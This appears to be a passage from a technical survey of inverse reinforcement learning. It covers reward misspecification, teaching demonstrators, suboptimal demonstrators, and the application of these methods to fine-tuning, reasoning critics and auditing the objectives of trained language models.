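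The discount factor is a more worrying case, because modellers often choose it by convention. Suppose a demonstrator can stop for a reward of 0 or take a detour that gives $a$ now and $b$ one step later. The true values are $a = -8$ and $b = 10$, and the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.9. The detour is therefore worth 1, and at $\beta = 1$ the demonstrator takes it 73 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.8 will accept any reward with

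$$a + 0.8b = 1.$$

Under the demonstrator's real discount factor, the detour is then worth $a + 0.9b = 1 + 0.1b$. The observer could infer a reward with $b = 10$ or one with $b = -20$ and $a = 17$, since both fit the observed choices perfectly. With the first, the detour is worth 2 and is still the better choice. With the second, it is worth −1, and the inferred preference is the reverse of the true one.

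Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, though in 2022 they had expected it to give one. They measure the error with a STARC distance, which runs from 0 for identical rankings of policies to 1 for opposite ones. No error in the discount factor is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5, and a distance of 0.5 is typical of two unrelated rewards. The same is true of errors in the transition probabilities.

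These are worst-case results, and the worst case can require extreme rewards. In the example, if the observer assumes 0.89 instead of 0.8, the detour is worth $1 + 0.01b$, so the preference reverses only if $b$ is below −100. An observer who can rule out such values of $b$ can rule out a reversal here. Skalse and Abate agree that limits on the reward may avoid some of the negative results, provided the true reward lies within those limits.

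Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny error in the policy itself can reverse the ranking. Take a demonstrator who picks one of two actions 51 per cent of the time. If sampling error or a slightly wrong model turns this into 49 per cent, the inferred preference is reversed. We can't solve this by setting a minimum size for rewards, because potential shaping can make a reward large without affecting the policy. The mistake does little harm if $\beta$ is 1, since the two actions then differ in value by only 0.04. If $\beta$ is really 0.01, the same choices imply a difference of 4.

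### Demonstrators who teach

People who know that someone is learning from them may behave differently. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model a teacher who picks trajectories for what an observer will infer from them:

$$P_{\text{show}}(\tau \mid r) \propto P_{\text{observer}}(r \mid \tau)^{\alpha}.$$

The observer in this formula assumes an ordinary Boltzmann demonstrator, and $\alpha$ determines how strongly the teacher favours informative trajectories.

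Suppose two paths to a goal are equally long, and one crosses a purple tile. The tile is safe, with a reward of 0, but the observer thinks it is equally likely to carry a penalty of 2. At $\beta = 1$, someone who is just doing the task crosses the tile 50 per cent of the time if it is safe and 12 per cent of the time if it isn't. Seeing someone cross therefore raises the observer's belief that the tile is safe to 81 per cent, while seeing them go round lowers it to 36 per cent. A teacher with $\alpha = 1$ chooses each path in proportion to the belief it would produce, and so crosses 69 per cent of the time. Fitting the standard likelihood to this behaviour gives purple tiles a reward of +0.8, although their true reward is 0.

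Ho and colleagues tested 58 people on a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles, where each colour was either safe or dangerous. Half of the participants only collected points. The other half, the teachers, knew that another person would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that this person's winnings would be added to the teacher's bonus. The teachers crossed a wider variety of safe tiles and often walked in loops. On average, they returned to an already visited state 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the first group.

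A standard maximum likelihood algorithm nevertheless recovered the rewards better from the teachers' demonstrations. One likely reason is that the researchers allowed only zero or negative rewards on tiles other than the goal. In the example above, this constraint changes the mistaken +0.8 to the correct 0. Without it, the algorithm could easily have inferred from the loops that the teachers liked coloured tiles.

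### When no demonstrator is close to optimal

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, consider groups whose members are all poor at most of the task. Their test grid has 20 portals that move an agent to another square. In one version, each demonstrator knows about a single portal and walks past the others. If a portal is a useful shortcut and one demonstrator in 20 uses it, a single-choice model fitted to the pooled data at $\beta = 1$ gives using the portal a value 2.9 lower than walking past it. The likelihood treats frequent behaviour as evidence of preference, but here most demonstrators walk past the portal only because they don't know about it.

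Kim and colleagues replace the noise model with a declared limit $\varepsilon_k$ on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. They keep only the rewards that satisfy

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every demonstrator } k.$$

Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of candidate rewards. The inferred reward is the one in the remaining set under which the demonstrators most outperform a poor baseline policy. The table shows how far the policy that is optimal under the true reward falls short of the best return under the inferred reward.

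| Demonstrators and method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last, maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last, declared limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows only one portal, maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Each knows only one portal, declared limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |

The last two rows are more impressive because none of their demonstrators is good at the task. One weakness of the measure is that a constant reward would score a perfect 0, since every policy is optimal under it. The method's rule for choosing a reward excludes constant ones, but a low score still doesn't prove that a planner using the reward would find the shortcuts.

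The method also depends on the declared limits, because a limit that is too tight excludes the true reward and one that is too loose rules out few others. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while watching performance on separate data. Their method doesn't need a probability model of mistakes, but someone still has to judge how bad the demonstrators are.

### Looking for misfit

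The simplest check compares how often the demonstrator took an action with how often the model predicted it. If the model gives an action probability $p$ and the demonstrator takes it $k$ times in $n$ visits, the standardised residual is

$$z = \frac{k - np}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}.$$

When the model is right and $n$ is fairly large, about 95 per cent of residuals fall between −2 and 2. The earlier observer who was almost certain of reward A expected action 1 in 88 of 100 choices and saw it in 67, a residual of −6.5. It is better to calculate residuals on held-out demonstrations, but even then they test the model only if the reward has too few free parameters to reproduce the choice frequencies. At the depot, the observer's two unknown rewards fit the two replacement rates exactly, so both residuals are zero even though the model is wrong.

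We can also hold the reward fixed and fit $\beta$ separately in different regions or at different times. If one road is two minutes faster and the driver takes it 88 per cent of the time by day and 62 per cent at night, the fitted $\beta$ falls from 1.0 to 0.24 per minute. Perhaps the driver is tired, or perhaps the slower road has better lighting and the reward needs a feature for lighting. The change in $\beta$ shows where to look but doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

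Ho and colleagues' data show the same pattern. When only orange tiles were dangerous, the best-fitting $\beta$ was 50 for the people doing the task and about 3 for the people teaching it. The two groups won similar amounts across the experiment, and the teaching model fitted the teachers better than the standard model did at any level of noise, so a modeller who took the teachers' low $\beta$ as a sign of carelessness would probably be wrong.

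Patterns in the residuals can suggest a particular bias. Shah and colleagues describe people who prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but sometimes take the 100 when the thirtieth day arrives. With a constant daily discount factor $\gamma$, the preference depends only on whether $110\gamma$ exceeds 100, which waiting doesn't change. A standard model will therefore overpredict patience close to the payment, underpredict it further away, or both. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives extra weight to near rewards, would fit better.

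A model can fit the behaviour better and still assume the wrong bias. In another of their examples, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but a researcher using a model with hyperbolic discounting could explain the same behaviour by concluding that the student enjoys writing late at night.

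### Errors that behaviour cannot reveal

A change in the environment can reveal some of these mistakes. The short-sighted manager looks like a planner with different costs until the better engine arrives, when the replacement rate is 19 per cent instead of the predicted 37. This check works because the observer has committed to one planner and one set of costs. An observer who can revise both after each wrong prediction will always find a pair that fits.

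We cannot distinguish a demonstrator who maximises a reward from one who minimises the negative of that reward by observing more behaviour, in any environment. Both have the same residuals and the same fitted $\beta$ in every region, and both respond in the same way to every new road or engine. To reject the second explanation, we need information beyond the choices, such as knowledge of what the demonstrator wants in some tasks. Even then, we have to assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in tasks where we don't know what they want.

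## Applying the methods to language models

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. We can treat this as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added. The policy is the model's probability for each possible next token.

While the model writes alone, every transition is certain, so with no discounting the trajectory and causal models coincide. A demonstrator writes reply $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

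$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(R(x,y))}{Z(x)},$$

where $R$ is the total reward of the reply's tokens and $Z(x)$ sums over every possible reply. Nobody can compute that sum for real text, but *supervised fine-tuning*, the standard way to train on demonstrations, doesn't need it. It maximises the log-probability of each demonstrated token given the text before it, which is a single-choice likelihood.

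Without its penalty on rewards, IQ-Learn maximises the same likelihood as fine-tuning. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) therefore conclude in *Beyond Imitation* that fine-tuning learns a reward as well as a policy. This is true, but the reward is again $\log \pi$, so it adds no information to the policy.

We could learn a little about other rewards from unlimited demonstrations. If the demonstrator gives one reply to a prompt twice as often as another, the two replies' total rewards differ by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. But we can add 5 to the reward for opening with a particular word and subtract 5 from the reward for whichever token comes next, without changing how likely any reply is. We therefore can't tell from demonstrations which token in a reply earned the reward. We also can't tell whether a good answer to one prompt has a higher reward than a good answer to another, because each prompt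 has its own $Z(x)$.

### When a tool or a user replies

A search tool or a user adds text that the model didn't choose. This makes the transitions random, so the trajectory and causal models no longer give the same probabilities. Suppose a demonstrator gets a reward of 1 for answering from memory and, for calling a tool, 3 if it works and −3 if it doesn't. If the tool works half the time, this is the same as the earlier gamble, and a demonstrator who follows the causal model calls the tool 27 per cent of the time.

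Fine-tuning still learns that the demonstrator calls the tool 27 per cent of the time, provided it counts only the demonstrator's tokens and not the tool's. But if the tool starts to work nine times in ten, the demonstrator will call it 80 per cent of the time, while the $\log \pi$ reward still predicts 27 per cent. The experiments below don't test this, because they all infer rewards from single replies written without tools.

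### Adding a penalty to fine-tuning

An inferred reward can improve on fine-tuning only if it draws on something besides the likelihood. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used IQ-Learn's squared penalty. For each demonstrated token $a$ in state $s$, they minimise

$$-\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\big(\log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2.$$

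The term in brackets is the reward given by the Bellman subtraction, and setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary fine-tuning. Using a single recorded next state causes no bias here, because each token leads to only one next state.

On models of up to 3 billion parameters, the penalty slightly improved accuracy and made replies more varied. The inferred rewards also tracked quality better than $\log \pi$ did. For summaries, their rank correlation with a standard measure of how much a summary overlaps with a reference was 0.64, against −0.05 for $\log \pi$. For maths problems, the rank correlation was only 0.17, against −0.02.

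The rewards in that comparison came from a version that also trained on some of the model's own replies. That extra training made the replies more varied but hardly more accurate. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest this is because a model can't delete a token it has written, so there is little to learn about recovering from mistakes. A robot that drifts off course, by contrast, can often be steered back.

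### Going beyond the demonstrations

Li and colleagues first fine-tuned a model, then continued training it by reinforcement learning on a reward for each token:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{final}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{half}}(a \mid s).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{half}}$ is a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning. Across four models and three sets of prompts, GPT-4o, the judge, preferred the new model's replies to the fine-tuned model's 55 to 67 per cent of the time. With $\log \pi_{\text{final}}$ alone as the reward, the new model lost to the fine-tuned one in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

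Plain $\log \pi$ probably fails because it tends to give short replies a higher total reward. If a model answers "Yes" 5 per cent of the time and otherwise writes one of thousands of longer replies, "Yes" may well be the most probable reply, and so the one with the highest total reward. Subtracting the halfway model's log-probabilities largely removes this bias.

The subtraction also changes the training objective. Suppose the halfway model gives a one-token answer a probability of 40 per cent and the final model gives it 50. If we maximise $\hat r$ with a penalty of weight 1 for departing from the final model, the probability rises to 60 per cent. The method therefore moves the policy further in the direction fine-tuning was already taking it. GPT-4o evidently rated the result highly, but the new policy is no longer trained to agree with the demonstrations, and the gain isn't evidence that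 $\hat r$ is what the demonstrators wanted.

### Critics for reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, while demonstrations often contain only the answer. The likelihood of an answer is then a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, which nobody can compute. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) avoids the sum with an adversarial method called RARO. A critic is given one answer from the demonstrator and one from the policy, and either labels one of them as the demonstrator's or declares a tie. The policy earns a reward when the critic labels the wrong answer, and a smaller reward for a tie. The same language model serves as both critic and policy.

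The table compares RARO with fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning with an automatic answer checker. The first two rows give the percentage of correct answers, and the third gives how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the demonstrator's.

| Task and model size | Fine-tuning | Best other method without a checker | RARO | With a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 from four numbers, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7 | 40.4 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
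| General maths, 7 billion | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9 | 5.1 | 25.0 | n/a |

These gains are large. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 44.2 on the maths problems before training and slightly less after fine-tuning. On the number puzzle, the RARO model learned to try a combination, detect that it was wrong and try another. A model that reasons at length can therefore recover from a mistake without deleting it, so training on its own text is probably more useful than it was in 2024.

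It matters that the critic compares the policy's answer with a demonstrator's. An earlier version judged each answer alone, and as the policy improved, the critic could only guess, just as GAIL's reward goes flat once the policy's visits match the demonstrator's. The finished critic still has some use after training. When it ran knockout tournaments between 16 of the model's own answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the maths problems rose from 41 to 54 per cent. But where a problem has one right answer, the critic may be learning partly to check whether two answers agree. Poetry is a better test of learning from demonstrations alone, and there the model still lost three times in four.

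### Whether the reward does the work

According to Cai and colleagues, Sun and van der Schaar's survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) showed that a classifier trained on demonstrations can choose the best of several sampled answers. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar train a classifier that can score every token of the reasoning. Their method, R-AIRL, uses the classifier's log-odds as the reward, as AIRL does.

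R-AIRL's positive examples are the demonstrations and any of the policy's own reasoning that reaches the demonstrator's final answer. Its negative examples are reasoning that reaches a different answer and demonstrations with errors inserted. R-AIRL uses these examples because a classifier trained only to separate the demonstrator's text from the policy's could do so by style.

With the best of three reward spacings, R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. On grade-school maths, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.1 per cent after fine-tuning and 85.8 per cent after R-AIRL with a reward only on the last token. With a reward on every token, the R-AIRL score was 38.4 per cent.

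However, matching the demonstrator's final answer is almost the same as using an answer key. When Fanconi and colleagues removed the matching in a test on a smaller model, accuracy fell from 56 to 31 per cent. Rewarding correct answers directly also did better than R-AIRL in all nine combinations. So on these tasks, most of the improvement in training probably comes from checking answers, with the learned reward as an imperfect substitute for those checks.

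The evidence that the learned reward is useful is stronger after training. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 sampled answers beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings, usually by a few points. Rewards trained on other datasets and other models also improved the choice among a fine-tuned model's answers in all 18 pairings tested. There would be no reason to expect GAIL's reward to transfer like this.

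The token scores can also help locate mistakes. When the researchers changed one number or operator in a correct solution, the steepest drop in one model's score fell within seven tokens of the change 81 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. Demonstrations can't show which token is at fault, so the classifier probably learned this from the errors inserted into its training data. A corrupted solution is identical to the original until the error, so there is no basis for scoring it lower before that point. The test used the same kinds of error as the training, so it is only weak evidence that the scores can locate subtler mistakes.

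### Reading an objective from a trained model

The other use of inverse reinforcement learning starts with a trained model and asks what its training rewarded. Developers often train a model to maximise a score for its replies, minus a penalty for departing from the original model $\pi_0$. If training reaches the optimum, the result is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(\beta R(x,y))}{Z(x)},$$

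where $1/\beta$ is the weight on the penalty. This is the trajectory model with $\pi_0$ as the baseline policy. An auditor is better placed here than someone studying a human driver, because the choice model follows from the training method. The auditor also knows that training maximised the reward, which rules out a model that minimises it.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried this on models whose reward they knew. They trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. They then paired non-toxic text from the trained models with toxic text from the models before that training, and fitted a reward that scored the non-toxic text higher by a margin. This method gives no probabilities. The fitted rewards classified sentences as toxic or not with 84 and 89 per cent accuracy.

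They also used the fitted rewards to train the original models again.

| Chance of a toxic reply | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training against toxicity | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| Trained on the true reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Trained on the fitted reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |

The results from the smaller model are reasonable evidence that the fitted reward works as a training signal, but those from the larger model are almost no evidence, because even training on the true reward barely changed its behaviour.

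Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, replace the margin with a Bayesian posterior. They treat a whole reply as one choice and the reward as a weighted sum of features, $\theta \cdot \phi(y)$. Given a reply $y^+$ from the trained model and $y^-$ from the original, the likelihood is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\alpha\,\theta \cdot (\phi(y^+) - \phi(y^-))\big)}.$$

Bou and colleagues describe this as the probability that the trained model prefers $y^+$, but the model never compares the two replies. It is better justified as the probability that $y^+$ is the reply that came from the trained model, given the two replies in shuffled order. The formula for $\pi$ above gives exactly this probability when $\alpha = \beta$.

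The average reward under the posterior correctly ranked 75 per cent of toxicity pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and 77 per cent for one with 8 billion. It correctly ranked about 73 per cent of helpfulness pairs for both models. Retraining the smaller model on the inferred toxicity reward reduced toxic replies about as much as retraining it on the true reward, but only after the posterior had been updated on at least two of the five batches of data. After one batch, the retrained model avoided toxicity by writing fragments such as "Edit. And".

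### How much ambiguity remained

Joselowitz and colleagues found eight rewards for the smaller model that classified toxicity about equally well. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences and others mainly rewarded harmless ones. They see this as a strength, since a developer can pick whichever suits the task. But an auditor who wants to know what a particular model was trained to do can't tell from these eight rewards.

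Bou and colleagues report that the posterior was far narrower after five batches than after one, with the logarithm of its volume falling from −196 to −897. With many weights, though, a small narrowing in each produces a large fall in volume. The model represents text with 2,048 numbers, and if the reward has one weight for each, the typical weight's standard deviation fell by only about 16 per cent. The accuracy on pairs didn't improve. The posterior also treats the weights as independent, so it can't represent two weights that are uncertain only in combination, which is the kind of ambiguity that matters most here.

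The checks on the uncertainty vary in strength. The spread of the reward had a correlation of 0.99 with a reply's distance from the training data, but this was almost guaranteed because the spread of a weighted sum of features is itself a kind of distance. A better result is that the spread separated replies to prompts containing irrelevant planted keywords from ordinary replies with a score of about 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. A toxicity classifier scored about 0.57.

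Retraining on the inferred reward is the most convincing check in both papers, but a reward can pass it without being the right one. An auditor with both models' probabilities could skip the inference and compute $\log \pi - \log \pi_0$ for any reply. If training reached its optimum, this score equals $\beta R$ up to a constant for each prompt, and retraining on it would reproduce the trained model, but the auditor still wouldn't know what the objective was. The fitted rewards are meant to be more informative, but their features are a language model's internal numbers, which have no plain meaning.

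In both studies, the researchers already knew that toxicity or helpfulness was the target, and they chose prompts to elicit it. The methods can therefore test a guess about a model's objective better than they can discover one. If training also rewarded flattery, for example, but none of the audit prompts invited it, the posterior could become very narrow with no sign that this part of the objective was missing.
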